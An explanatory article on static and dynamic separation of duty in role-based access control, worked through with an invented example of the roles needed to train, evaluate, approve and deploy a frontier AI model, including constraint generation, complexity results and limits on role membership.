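# Static and dynamic separation of duty in training, evaluating and releasing frontier AI models

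## Roles, sessions and the steps from a training run to a release

Separation of duty is a security principle that divides a sensitive task among several people, so that at least two of them must take part to complete it. Banks and armed forces have long used it, sometimes calling it the two-man rule. In computer systems, administrators usually apply it through role-based access control, which gives people permissions through the roles they hold. Static separation of duty restricts which roles one person may hold, while dynamic separation of duty restricts which roles one person may use at the same time.

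Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, have two reasons to care about separation of duty. First, a finished model is a set of files that an employee with access could copy. Second, before the public gets the model, somebody has to test it and somebody has to decide that the results are good enough. An employee who could do both alone could release a model that nobody else had checked.

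### Two keys and a purchase order

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, traces the first appearance of separation of duty in the computer security literature to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who called it separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham, who had observed in 1973 that a lock with two keys is sturdier and more flexible than a lock with one. If different people hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. The second key protects against a dishonest employee, and equally against an outsider who has tricked an honest employee or stolen their password. Security staff use the word "insider" both for a person who misuses the access the organization gave them and for a person whose access an attacker has taken over.

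The standard illustration comes from David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney, who compared military and commercial security policies in a 1987 paper. The paper drew enough attention that several computing bodies called a three-day workshop that October to respond to it, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (NIST is the US standards agency). Clark and Wilson's example is a company buying goods, which takes four steps:

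1. Someone orders the goods and records the details of the order.
2. Someone records the arrival of the invoice and checks it against the order.
3. Someone checks that the goods have arrived and that they match the invoice.
4. Someone authorizes payment against the invoice.

If one clerk orders goods from a cousin's firm, records an invoice, confirms a delivery that never took place, and pays, the computer's records will all agree even though the company has paid for nothing. Clark and Wilson saw that software alone could not catch this. A computer can check its records against each other, but it can't check whether the goods reached the warehouse, so people have to make sure the records match what happened. Their remedy was to split the operation into parts and have a different person carry out each one.

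Li and colleagues think that requiring a different person for each of the four steps may be too strict, since little harm comes of letting the person who placed the order also record the invoice. They suggest two milder requirements, that at least three people share the four steps and that whoever places the order never authorizes the payment. The second is needed because, under the first alone, one person could take the dangerous pair of steps, ordering and authorizing payment, while two others handled the invoice and the delivery.

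The first demand is an example of a separation policy, which sets the minimum number of people, *k*, needed to hold all the permissions for a task. Here *k* is three. The policy does not protect against *k* people who agree to cheat together. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (2001), say the purpose is to make fraud and major errors impossible without deliberate collusion. They add that organizations make collusion less likely by giving the separate steps to people with different skills or divergent interests.

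### Users, roles and sessions

Role-based access control supplies the vocabulary for turning a rule about clerks into one that a computer can apply. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) made the early case for it in *Role-Based Access Controls*. Most commercial systems at the time let users pass on access to any file they controlled. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that in many organizations the files belong to the employer, and that access should follow a person's function. In a hospital, a doctor may prescribe medicine but may not hand that power to a nurse, and a pharmacist may dispense a drug but not prescribe it.

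In their bank example, a teller who enters a deposit and an accounting supervisor who enters a correction need exactly the same read and write access to the same files. The two jobs differ in the program each person may run and in what that program writes to the log, so a rule based only on file access could not separate them.

Most later work uses the definitions in the 2001 proposal. A *user* is a human being, although Ferraiolo and colleagues allow that the concept could extend to machines and autonomous agents. A *permission* is an approval to perform an operation, such as reading or writing, on one or more protected objects, such as a file or a database table. A *role* is a job function with its authority and responsibility, which the computer represents as a named set of permissions. *Role assignment* is the relation between users and roles. One user may hold many roles and many users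 may hold one role, and the same goes for permissions and roles. This saves work when an employee changes jobs, because an administrator can replace one role with another instead of changing each permission.

A user opens a *session*, for instance by logging in, and within it switches on some or all of the roles they hold, a step called *role activation*. If P(r) is the set of permissions of role r, the session's permissions are the union of P(r) over its active roles. A doctor who also administers the hospital's database can open a session with only the doctor role active, so that a mistake in that session cannot delete the patient records. Each session belongs to one user, but a user may have several sessions open at once and then has the combined permissions of all of them.

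Roles may also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role acquires the permissions of the roles below it. Anyone who holds the senior role is therefore also authorized for the junior ones.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved the NIST proposal as an American national standard in 2004. The edition now on sale, INCITS's *Information technology* (2012), was reaffirmed in 2022. The standard contains two kinds of separation constraint. Static separation of duty limits the roles that an administrator may assign to one user, and dynamic separation of duty limits the roles that may be active in one session. Researchers had proposed many others by 2001, including rules about particular users and particular objects. Ferraiolo and colleagues included only features that already had at least one working implementation, and they knew of no commercial product that implemented the more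 advanced static rules. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue, a companion standard has since added constraints that apply while a system is running, including rules that depend on attributes of the user or the situation. *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role-Based Access Control* argues that the main standard has design flaws and technical errors that could lead vendors to build systems with different meanings under the same name.

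The words "static" and "dynamic" cause confusion. In 1992, Ferraiolo and Kuhn used dynamic separation to mean that one person could both initiate and authorize payments, but could not authorize a payment that he or she had initiated. That rule depends on the history of each payment, not on sessions, whereas the standard uses "dynamic" for a rule about sessions only. The plainer names *static exclusion* and *session exclusion* avoid this confusion and describe a mechanism. Whether that mechanism achieves a given separation policy depends on which permissions each role contains.

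### From a training run to a release

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it has learned. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* (2024), thieves want the weights because they are the product of expensive training and so are worth a lot of money. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training or accepting the developer's safeguards.

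In a training run, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, using many processors, so that the model gets better at its task. From time to time the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and a single run produces many checkpoints. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens behavior that earned a reward.

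Testing starts well before training ends. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it hardened its research systems. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while staff trained and evaluated smaller ones. The people with authority to start and stop runs are therefore making safety decisions long before anyone discusses a release.

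Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the models, describes their evaluation in some detail. Anthropic takes snapshots (checkpoints) during training and also keeps variants, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers need this version because they can't measure how much a model could help with dangerous requests if it refuses them. Staff evaluate several snapshots and base the final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Outside evaluators also test some versions, and their findings inform the launch decision.

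The specialists who probed Mythos 5.1 for help with biological and chemical weapons generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic considered representative. Anthropic had good reason for this, but it means that some of the evidence behind a release comes from a different snapshot than the one the public gets. People therefore have to judge whether the two are similar enough and keep track of which is which.

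The next step is release approval, the recorded decision that a given checkpoint may go into service. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff first run evaluations meant to detect whether the model has reached a higher risk tier. The company then documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold, drawing on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The same process covers continued development and internal use, which may begin before customers have access to the model. To deploy the approved checkpoint, engineers copy it to the machines that serve users and open it to traffic.

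All of these stages also depend on people who run the systems that protect the model. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, access controls that include approval by more than one party, and detailed logs. Storage administrators manage the systems that hold the checkpoints. Others manage the encryption keys, without which a stolen file is useless, or decide who holds which role, or keep the logs that would show a theft. Some of this work is partly automated, though someone still has to administer the service that grants access. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, on the company's arrangements in 2024, describes a key management service and an in-house system called AccessManager that gives researchers access for a limited time. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had cut back standing privileges, meaning access that a person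 keeps whether or not they need it that day.

### Two harms and four roles

Separation of duty at an AI developer is meant to prevent a single person from taking the weights, and to prevent a single person from deploying a model that did badly in its evaluations or a checkpoint that someone changed after them.

Releasing a model, like the purchase in Clark and Wilson's example, takes a chain of steps, each with its own record. The danger is that the records agree with each other but the model in service is not the one they describe. Theft takes only one act by a person who can read the files and has a way to carry them out, so the developer has to add a second step, for example by requiring a colleague's consent before the files open.

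A small invented example illustrates the chain of steps. Real developers are organized differently and have far more roles. In the example, putting a model into service takes four permissions, and each belongs to one role.

| Role | Permission | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | train | Run training and save new checkpoints |
| Evaluator | evaluate | Test a checkpoint and record the results |
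| Approver | approve | Record the release approval for a checkpoint |
| Deployer | deploy | Load an approved checkpoint onto the machines that serve users |

If the approval system accepts only checkpoints with evaluation results on record, and the serving machines accept only checkpoints with a release approval, a new model cannot reach users unless somebody exercises each of the four permissions. The Approver only writes a record, so that role needs no access to the weights.

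Defining four roles does not ensure that four different people hold them. Role assignment is many-to-many, and Ferraiolo and colleagues require even the simplest conforming system to let a user exercise the permissions of several roles at once. An administrator could therefore assign one engineer to all four roles. That engineer could then train a model, pass it in evaluation, approve it and release it in a single session, with every record in order. This assignment achieves only *k* = 1, meaning no separation of duty.

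## Static separation: roles that one person may never hold together

An administrator can stop one engineer from holding all four release roles by using static exclusion, a rule that limits which roles one person may hold. A computer can check such a rule quickly, but it is harder to tell whether the rule ensures that every release takes as many people as the administrator intended.

### The aim and the mechanism

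Li and colleagues distinguish the aim of separation from the mechanism. They express the aim as a policy, ssod({p1, …, pn}, k), where p1 to pn are the task's permissions and k is between 2 and n. An access system satisfies the policy if no k − 1 users together hold all n permissions. In their version of the purchasing example, Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. This assignment satisfies the policy with k = 2 because neither can complete a purchase alone, but violates it with k = 3 because they can complete one together.

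The mechanism is a constraint, written smer({r1, …, rm}, t), that forbids any user to hold t or more of the m roles. "Smer" stands for "statically mutually exclusive roles". Usually there are two roles and t = 2, so nobody may hold both. A constraint on a longer list is shorthand for several smaller ones. For example, smer({Trainer, Evaluator, Approver}, 2) bans holding Trainer with Evaluator, Trainer with Approver, or Evaluator with Approver.

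A constraint limits the roles of one person, whereas a policy limits the permissions of a group, so a constraint can easily achieve less than it seems to. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of an organization that lets each person hold at most two of its four purchasing roles. If each role carries one of the four permissions needed for a purchase, that rule guarantees only that a purchase takes at least two people, because two people could hold two roles each.

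Li and colleagues say that a set of constraints *enforces* a policy if every possible assignment of people to roles that satisfies the constraints also satisfies the policy. This is a strong guarantee because it covers people the organization has not hired yet. But it may no longer hold if an administrator changes the role hierarchy or the permissions of a role, because the definition assumes that both stay the same.

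Li and colleagues see two dangers in the standard's use of the term "separation of duty" for the constraints themselves. An administrator may set up constraints without writing down the policy, so nobody can say whether the constraints are enough. Or the administrator may start with a clear policy and later change a role's permissions, so that the constraints no longer enforce the policy.

### Constraints for a release

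Suppose the developer in the four-role example adopts two policies:

- The *three-person policy*, ssod({train, evaluate, approve, deploy}, 3): putting a new model into service takes at least three people.
- The *train–approve policy*, ssod({train, approve}, 2): nobody can both train models and approve their release.

The developer needs both, for the same reason that the purchasing example needed two rules.

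Li and colleagues give an algorithm that produces constraints from a policy. It first restates the policy in terms of roles. In the example, each permission belongs to exactly one role, so the three-person policy becomes a rule that no two people may hold all four roles between them.

The second step uses a counting argument. If nobody may hold t or more roles from a list, each person can hold at most t − 1 of them, so k − 1 people can hold at most (k − 1)(t − 1). Covering a list with one more role than that therefore takes at least k people. For k = 3, the list needs three roles if t = 2 and five if t = 3. The example has only four roles, so the algorithm gives four constraints, one for each set of three roles, all with t = 2.

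| Roles in the constraint (t = 2) | Role left out | Does it also enforce the train–approve policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer, Evaluator, Approver | Deployer | Yes |
| Trainer, Approver, Deployer | Evaluator | Yes |
| Trainer, Evaluator, Deployer | Approver | No |
| Evaluator, Approver, Deployer | Trainer | No |

Each of the four constraints is enough to enforce the three-person policy, and each is *minimal*, meaning that no less restrictive set of constraints would also enforce it. Li and colleagues prove that no other single constraint is minimal. With five roles and k = 3, there would be eleven minimal constraints: ten that each list three roles with t = 2, and one that lists all five with t = 3.

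The best choice here is probably smer({Trainer, Evaluator, Approver}, 2). No one may hold two of these roles, so filling them takes three different people, as the three-person policy requires, and no Trainer can also be an Approver, as the train–approve policy requires. Anyone in these roles may also be a Deployer, which adds little risk because the serving machines accept only checkpoints with a release approval.

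The constraint on Trainer, Approver and Deployer also enforces both policies, but it does not restrict Evaluator. The person who trained a model could therefore also evaluate it and pass it, which neither policy forbids. A developer that wants to prevent this should add a third policy, ssod({train, evaluate}, 2), instead of relying on a constraint that happens to prevent it.

Chen and Li (2006), in *Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty*, extended the search to combinations of constraints. For four roles and k = 3 their program found eight minimal sets. Four of them are the constraints in the table. In each of the other four, one role stands alone. With Trainer as the lone role, the set has these constraints:

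- Nobody may hold Trainer together with any of the other three roles.
- Nobody may hold all three of Evaluator, Approver and Deployer.

This set also enforces the train–approve policy and needs three people, because a Trainer can hold no other role and the other three roles need at least two holders. It is stricter on Trainers, who may no longer deploy, but it lets one person be both Evaluator and Approver. Which set is better depends on whether the developer is shorter of people who can deploy or of people who can judge evaluations.

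### A new role breaks the constraint

Suppose the developer has chosen smer({Trainer, Evaluator, Approver}, 2). It later creates a Research Lead role, with the permissions evaluate and approve, for senior staff who run evaluations and sign off on the results. Nobody adds the new role to the constraint.

To find out whether the policies still hold, Li and colleagues ask whether somebody could violate a policy without violating any constraint. They translate this into a satisfiability problem, the problem of determining whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is true.

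For the train–approve policy, k is 2, so the problem concerns a single person. Each role has one variable, which is true if the person holds that role: T for Trainer, E for Evaluator, A for Approver and L for Research Lead.

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| T | Only Trainer has the permission to train |
| A or L | Approver and Research Lead both have the permission to approve |
| not T, or not E | Nobody may hold both Trainer and Evaluator |
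| not T, or not A | Nobody may hold both Trainer and Approver |
| not E, or not A | Nobody may hold both Evaluator and Approver |

T must be true, so E and A must be false. Since A is false, L must be true. These values satisfy all five conditions, so an engineer, Ann, may be both Trainer and Research Lead. She can then train a model and approve it without the access system detecting a violation.

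The effect on the three-person policy is even worse. No constraint mentions Deployer, so Ann can take that role too and hold all four permissions. Creating a role out of two existing permissions has cut the number of people needed for a release from three to one.

The fix is to add smer({Trainer, Deployer, Research Lead}, 2). Two minimal lists of roles now carry all four permissions: the original four roles, and the shorter list of Trainer, Research Lead and Deployer. Under the three-person policy, the shorter list must take three people, so the added constraint requires a different holder for each of its roles.

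Both policies now hold. The new constraint adds the condition "not T, or not L" to the satisfiability problem. T must still be true, so A and L must both be false, leaving no way to approve. No assignment of values satisfies every condition, which proves that no single person can ever collect both permissions.

Under the three-person policy, two people cannot train, evaluate, approve and deploy between them. Trainer now excludes every other role, so whoever trains can do nothing else, and the second person would have to evaluate, approve and deploy. Deploying requires the Deployer role, which excludes Research Lead. This person would therefore need both Evaluator and Approver, and the original constraint forbids that pair.

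Chen and Li's program can find such repairs automatically. It starts from the existing constraints, looks for an assignment that satisfies them but violates a policy, adds a constraint that rules out this assignment, and repeats until no such assignment is left. In the example it could go like this:

1. Ann holds Trainer and Research Lead, so she can train and approve. The program bans that pair.
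2. Ann holds Trainer and Deployer while Ben holds Research Lead, and between them they have all four permissions. The program bans Trainer with Deployer.
3. Ann holds Trainer while Ben holds Research Lead and Deployer, and again they have all four. The program bans Research Lead with Deployer.

The three bans together make up the constraint on Trainer, Deployer and Research Lead. The program can try every possible repair or stop at each step and let the administrator choose.

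After the repair, Trainers can no longer deploy, so anyone who holds both the Trainer and Deployer roles has to give one up. The repaired constraints are also slightly stricter than necessary. They still ban holding Evaluator with Approver, although a Research Lead has the permissions of both. The developer could replace that ban with one on holding Evaluator, Approver and Deployer all together, and both policies would still hold. Chen and Li have a second algorithm for this, which starts from constraints that work and weakens them as long as the policies still hold.

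### Shared permissions and senior roles

The Research Lead role caused trouble because it duplicated permissions that the constraint was supposed to keep apart. Richard Kuhn of NIST described this kind of leak in his 1997 paper *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*. In his example, roles P and Q are mutually exclusive, and Q has privileges b and c. Role R also has b, and role S also has c. A user with role P can't be given Q, but can be given R and S, and so gets all of Q's privileges.

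Kuhn's safety condition is that no user may have all the privileges for a task, which is the separation policy with k = 2. Kuhn asked how far roles could share privileges without violating this condition, and compared several rules. The strictest is *complete exclusion*, under which a role that is mutually exclusive with another may not share any of its privileges with any role in the system. The loosest is *partial exclusion*, under which each of two exclusive roles must have at least one privilege that the other lacks.

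Kuhn proved that complete exclusion, combined with static exclusion, is sufficient for safety if the organization divides the task's privileges among mutually exclusive roles. Partial exclusion is necessary but not sufficient, because a user can get round the rule through roles R and S even when P and Q have entirely different privileges.

Under complete exclusion, the administrator could not have created a Research Lead role with its own approve permission, because Approver already had that permission. The rule is simple to apply because the administrator only has to check whether a permission already belongs to an exclusive role. It is also stricter than necessary, since the repaired example violates it but still enforces both policies.

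Kuhn also suggested giving each sensitive privilege to only one role and letting other roles inherit it. Research Lead would then have no permissions of its own. It would be senior to Evaluator and Approver, and anyone who held it would count as a member of both.

Counting inherited roles under smer({Trainer, Evaluator, Approver}, 2) closes the leak, but nobody could then be a Research Lead, because they would belong to two of the three listed roles. Kuhn proved in general that no role can be senior to two mutually exclusive roles. A system with even one exclusive pair therefore can't have a "root" role that contains all the others. Organizations used to an all-powerful administrator role have to give it up, at least for the permissions a policy covers.

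Chen and Li call a set of constraints *incompatible* with a role hierarchy if it makes some role in the hierarchy impossible for anyone to hold. Li and colleagues' algorithm can produce such sets because it ignores the hierarchy, and Chen and Li's later work aimed partly to avoid them.

A good solution for the developer is to make Trainer exclude each of the other three roles and to let nobody hold all of Evaluator, Approver and Deployer. A Research Lead counts as both Evaluator and Approver, which is allowed. The same person can't also be a Trainer, because Trainer excludes Evaluator, or a Deployer, because they would then hold all three of the other roles. These constraints satisfy both policies and keep the Research Lead role usable without a constraint that names it.

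Static separation works only if the access system counts inherited roles. Under the ANSI standard, it should. In one of the standard's examples, an Accounts Receivable Supervisor inherits the Accounts Receivable Clerk's ban on also being a Billing Clerk. But *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role-Based Access Control* points out that a role hierarchy can mean several things. In some systems, holders of a senior role receive the permissions of its junior roles without becoming members of them. An administrator could then create a role senior to both Trainer and Approver and give it to one person, who would have both sets of permissions without belonging to either role. A developer should find out which kind of system it has before relying on inheritance.

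### Policies that constraints cannot enforce

Some divisions of permissions among roles make a policy impossible to enforce by restricting which roles one person may combine. If the policy requires at least k people for a task, but k − 1 roles together carry all the permissions for it, then k − 1 people can hold one role each and complete the task. Nobody holds more than one role, so no such restriction can prevent this.

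Suppose the developer decides that evaluating and approving should also take two people, and adds the policy ssod({evaluate, approve}, 2). If the Research Lead role has both permissions, anyone with that role violates the policy, so the developer has to remove one permission from the role. The same problem can be harder to notice when k is larger. If the developer also had a role with train and deploy, one person in that role and one Research Lead could together release a model, and no constraint could enforce the three-person policy.

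Li and colleagues prove that this is the only obstacle, and that it arises only when none of the k − 1 roles is senior to any other role. If one of them is senior, an administrator can enforce the policy by making that role mutually exclusive with a role below it, but then nobody can hold the senior role. Chen and Li require every role to remain usable. Under their stricter definition, the policy cannot be enforced if some k − 1 roles together carry all the permissions, wherever those roles stand in the hierarchy.

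Even where constraints can enforce a policy, they often rule out harmless assignments too. Li and colleagues call enforcement *precise* if the constraints permit every assignment that is safe, provided that every role has a holder. They examine requirements at the level of roles, where at least k people must be needed to hold n roles, and find two cases in which precise enforcement is possible:

- If k = 2, the constraint is that nobody may hold all n roles.
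- If k = n, the constraint is that nobody may hold any two of them.

For every k in between, no set of constraints is precise. For example, with the four release roles and k = 3, it is safe for Ann to be Trainer and Evaluator, Ben Approver and Cleo Deployer, since it takes all three of them to cover the roles. It is also safe for Dev to be Approver and Deployer, Eve Trainer and Finn Evaluator. A precise set of constraints would have to permit both arrangements. But constraints apply to each person separately, so they would also permit a company in which Ann and Dev keep these roles. Those two would hold all four roles between them, which violates the requirement.

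The developer therefore has to choose which harmless assignments to give up. The constraint smer({Trainer, Evaluator, Approver}, 2) rules out Ann's arrangement and allows Dev's. The algorithm leaves this staffing choice to the administrator.

### How hard the checks are

Three checks of very different difficulty come up in practice: whether the current assignment satisfies the constraints, whether it satisfies the policy, and whether the constraints enforce the policy.

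Checking the constraints is fast. For each constraint, the computer counts how many of the listed roles each user holds and compares the count with t. When an administrator gives one person a new role, the computer needs to check only that person's roles.

Checking the policy directly means looking for k − 1 people who together hold all the permissions. Li and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-complete. For such problems, a "no" answer always has a short proof (here, the names of the k − 1 people), but no known method is fast on every large case. Li and colleagues' proof uses the set covering problem, which asks whether a given number of sets from a collection can together cover a whole list of items. Looking for the k − 1 people is the same problem, with permissions as the items and each person's permissions as a set.

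However, the check gets harder as k grows. For k = 2, the computer only has to check each person's permissions. For k = 3, it can check every pair of people. A developer with 3,000 employees has about 4.5 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can check quickly, and it can skip anyone who holds none of the permissions in the policy.

Verifying that constraints enforce a policy is also coNP-complete, and a small k does not help in general. Li and colleagues prove this for arguably the simplest case, in which every constraint bans a pair of roles and k = 2. The problem is hard because several roles can carry the same permission. A person can then get that permission in several ways, and each choice rules out some of the choices for the next permission. Li and colleagues show that any satisfiability problem of a certain hard kind can be rewritten as a question about roles. Each variable becomes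 a role, each condition that at least one of three variables be true becomes a permission shared by three roles, and each condition that two variables not both be true becomes an exclusive pair of roles.

For larger values of k, checking whether a set of exclusive pairs enforces a policy can be hard even when no roles share permissions. Suppose a policy requires at least four people. It can be violated if three people can hold all the roles between them without any one person holding both roles in an exclusive pair. If each role is a point, each exclusive pair is a line between two points, and each person is a color, the question becomes whether three colors are enough to color the points so that no line joins two points of the same color. This coloring problem is NP-complete.

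Li and colleagues called the result for exclusive pairs "quite surprising" and wrote that it cast doubt on an approach researchers had accepted without question for years. They still concluded, for convincing reasons, that organizations should not give up on constraints. Satisfiability solvers work well on most practical cases, and Chen and Li's tool uses an off-the-shelf one, MiniSAT. An organization also needs to verify its constraints only when it gives a relevant permission to a role or adds to the hierarchy, whereas people change roles often. Finally, the size of the problem depends on the number of roles, and organizations usually have far fewer roles than users.

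Li and colleagues cite a study of Dresdner Bank for evidence on the numbers of users and roles. Schaad, Moffett and Jacob report in *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* that the bank had about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. It defined a role as a combination of an official position, such as Group Manager, and a job function, such as financial analyst. Its 65 positions and 368 functions could have produced 23,920 roles, but most combinations did not exist in practice. Every night the system loaded new staff data from the personnel department, so role assignments could change daily. A fast check suits these daily changes, and an occasional slow check is acceptable for the rest of the work.

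The difficulty should hardly matter at an AI developer, because only roles that carry a permission named in a policy are relevant, and there may be few of them. With twenty such roles, one person could hold about a million different combinations. A computer can go through them all, discard those that the constraints forbid, and record which of the four release permissions each remaining combination provides. Each permission is either present or absent, so there are only 16 possible results. To check the three-person policy, the computer then tests whether any two of the results it recorded together cover all four permissions.

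A developer can also avoid verification by using the algorithm to generate its constraints from its policies, and regenerating them whenever a role's permissions change. Li and colleagues consider this the most promising approach. Whether the developer verifies its constraints or regenerates them, somebody has to remember to do it. Checking five short conditions is enough to detect the Research Lead problem, but the person who creates the role may not know that there is anything to check.

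The check also has to cover everyone who has access. Dresdner Bank had hundreds of consultants and freelancers at a time who were not in its personnel database. The staff who ran the access system created their accounts and assigned them applications directly instead of through roles. Schaad and colleagues noted that this broke the bank's own control principles. A constraint on roles can't stop a person from collecting permissions that are assigned outside roles.

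### Changing roles between two steps

Static exclusion has a further weakness even if the constraints are right and somebody verifies them after every change. Both policies and constraints concern what people hold at one moment, but a purchase or a release takes time.

In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then replaces this permission with one to authorize payments, and Bob pays for the order he placed. Bob never held both permissions at once, so the system satisfied the policy throughout, but one person still performed both steps.

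The same can happen with a model. Ann trains a checkpoint as a Trainer. Before the evaluations are finished, she moves to another team, gives up the Trainer role and becomes an Approver. Her checkpoint then comes up for approval. An access system with smer({Trainer, Evaluator, Approver}, 2) would let her approve it. This can happen without any dishonesty, since people change jobs and someone who knows the model well may seem a natural choice to approve it. But if Ann made a mistake in training, or wants to hide something, the independent check that the train–approve policy was meant to provide is missing.

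Static separation misses more conflicts when people change roles for short periods. At Dresdner Bank an employee normally had one role but could have up to four, for instance when a colleague was ill. If an organization reassigns people that readily, someone could perform one step on Monday, switch roles overnight and perform a conflicting step on Tuesday, and a nightly check of the constraints would find no violation on either day.

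Li and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to clear all unfinished tasks that involve a permission before taking that permission away from someone. Ann then couldn't become an Approver until the company had released or abandoned every checkpoint she trained. This may work for purchase orders, which a company pays or cancels, but a developer may keep a checkpoint for a long time and return to it later. The second remedy is to treat unfinished tasks specially, for example by recording who performed each step of a task and checking that record before the next step. Ann could then become an Approver at once and approve any checkpoint except those she had trained.

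## Limits on how many people may hold a role

Static exclusion does not limit how many people may hold a role. Under smer({Trainer, Evaluator, Approver}, 2), a developer could make 300 employees Approvers, and the access system would allow it as long as none of them was also a Trainer or an Evaluator. A dishonest Trainer could then look for an accomplice among 300 Approvers. To prevent this, the developer needs a rule on *role cardinality*, the minimum or maximum number of people who may hold a role.

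### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Writers on access control use "cardinality", the mathematical word for the number of members in a set, for two different limits. Ferraiolo and colleagues use it for the threshold t in an exclusion constraint. So does Apache Directory's *Set Dynamic Separation of Duty (DSD) Set Cardinality*, the manual page for a command that sets the threshold anywhere from 2 to the number of roles in the constraint. Gavrila and Barkley's *Formal Specification for Role Based Access Control User/Role and Role/Role Relationship Management* uses it for the largest number of users in a role. With a cardinality of 3, a user of Apache's software may have up to two of the listed roles active in a session, while in Gavrila and Barkley's tool up to three people may hold a role.

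Both numbers also differ from the number of approvals needed for one decision. A developer might have five Approvers and require any two of them to sign each release.

| Number | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold t | Roles of one person | Nobody may hold two of the listed roles (t = 2) |
| Role cardinality | People in one role | At least three and at most five Approvers |
| Approvals per decision | People who sign one decision | Two Approvers sign each release |

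### Counting the holders

Let U(r) be the set of users who hold role r, either directly or because they hold a role senior to it. The rule is then

min(r) ≤ |U(r)| ≤ max(r),

where the bars mean "the number of members". The textbook excerpt in GlobalSpec's *Access Control Systems* gives both halves of this rule, and it counts inherited users for the same reason that exclusion constraints have to.

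Suppose the developer sets a maximum of five Approvers and assigns three people to the role directly. The two Research Leads also count because their role is senior to Approver, so U(Approver) already has five members. Appointing a third Research Lead would break the limit, even though only three people would be assigned directly to Approver.

When an administrator assigns someone to a role, Gavrila and Barkley's tool checks the limits on that role and every role below it. When an administrator places one role above another, the tool checks how many people the junior role would then have. A new role has no limit until somebody sets one. Jansen (1998), in *A Revised Model for Role-Based Access Control*, adds that a senior role's limit must not be higher than that of any role below it. A limit of eight Research Leads would be misleading if Approvers were limited to five, since every Research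 Lead counts as an Approver.

Duplicated permissions weaken this limit just as they weaken exclusion constraints. If Research Lead has its own approve permission instead of inheriting one, a developer with five Approvers and 30 Research Leads has 35 people who could approve a release, and no limit is broken. To find out how many people have the permission, the developer has to list every role that carries it and count each holder once.

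The computer also counts accounts, not people, so two colleagues who share an account count as one holder. A person with two accounts counts as two, and could use them to hold two roles that are supposed to exclude each other.

### What a maximum does

Limiting how many people hold a role reduces the number who could misuse it or be deceived by an attacker. In its study of how attackers might steal model weights, the US research organization RAND (2024) points out that a recruiter can hide who they are and choose a story that fits the target's beliefs. For example, they may tell an employee who thinks AI should advance more slowly that a scheme would slow it down. Loyal employees are therefore vulnerable too, and much of the risk from insiders comes from well-meaning people who make mistakes.

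Suppose that each holder of a role has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing it or falling for a trick. With n holders, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2% for 20 people, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the formula assumes that the holders' chances are independent. A real attacker would look for the most promising target, and would have more to choose from if more people held the role.

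When a task takes two people in different roles, the number of pairs who could collude also matters. With 40 Trainers and 5 Approvers, and nobody in both roles, there are 40 × 5 = 200 such pairs. With 20 Approvers there are 800. In the first case, each Approver is in 40 pairs and each Trainer is in only five, so removing one Approver has the same effect as removing eight Trainers. Removing the Approver is also much easier, because a developer needs many people to train models and few to approve them.

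All 200 pairs depend on the same five Approvers, so they are not 200 separate chances of fraud. If all five are honest and careful, no pair can succeed. At the invented rate of 1 in 1,000 used earlier, the chance that both roles contain at least one compromised person in a given year is about 1 in 5,100 with five Approvers and 1 in 1,300 with 20, so four times as many pairs means almost exactly four times the chance. The true chances are probably higher, because colluders find each other through friendship or shared work, and an Approver who has just moved over from the training team knows most of the Trainers.

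### What a minimum does

If the developer appoints only one Trainer, one Evaluator and one Approver, any absence stops releases. If each of them is away one working day in ten, independently of the others, all three are present on 73% of days (0.9³). With two holders per role, both holders of a given role are away on 1% of days, and all three roles have someone present on 97% of days. This takes at least six people, since nobody may hold two of these roles. All six can also be Deployers, so that role needs no extra staff.

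Understaffing also weakens security. An Approver who is about to go on vacation may give a colleague their password so that a release can go ahead. The log will show the Approver's name, and if the colleague is a Trainer, one person has trained and approved the model. Even the lowest of RAND's five security levels bans sharing accounts, but people are more likely to follow that rule if they don't need to share passwords to get their work done.

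The number of people a developer needs depends on the exclusion threshold, t. If m roles need b holders each, there are m × b places to fill. Nobody may hold t or more of those roles, so each person can fill at most t − 1 places, and the developer needs at least m × b / (t − 1) people, rounded up. Three roles with two holders each need at least six people if t = 2 and at least three if t = 3.

The looser threshold helps under the constraints that kept the Research Lead role usable, where Trainer excludes the other roles and nobody may hold all of Evaluator, Approver and Deployer. Two Trainers are still necessary, but three people can fill the other roles twice over:

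- Ben is an Evaluator and an Approver.
- Cleo is an Approver and a Deployer.
- Dev is a Deployer and an Evaluator.

Five people are then enough, and they can cover every role on about 96% of days, but the developer has to accept that Ben may evaluate and approve the same model.

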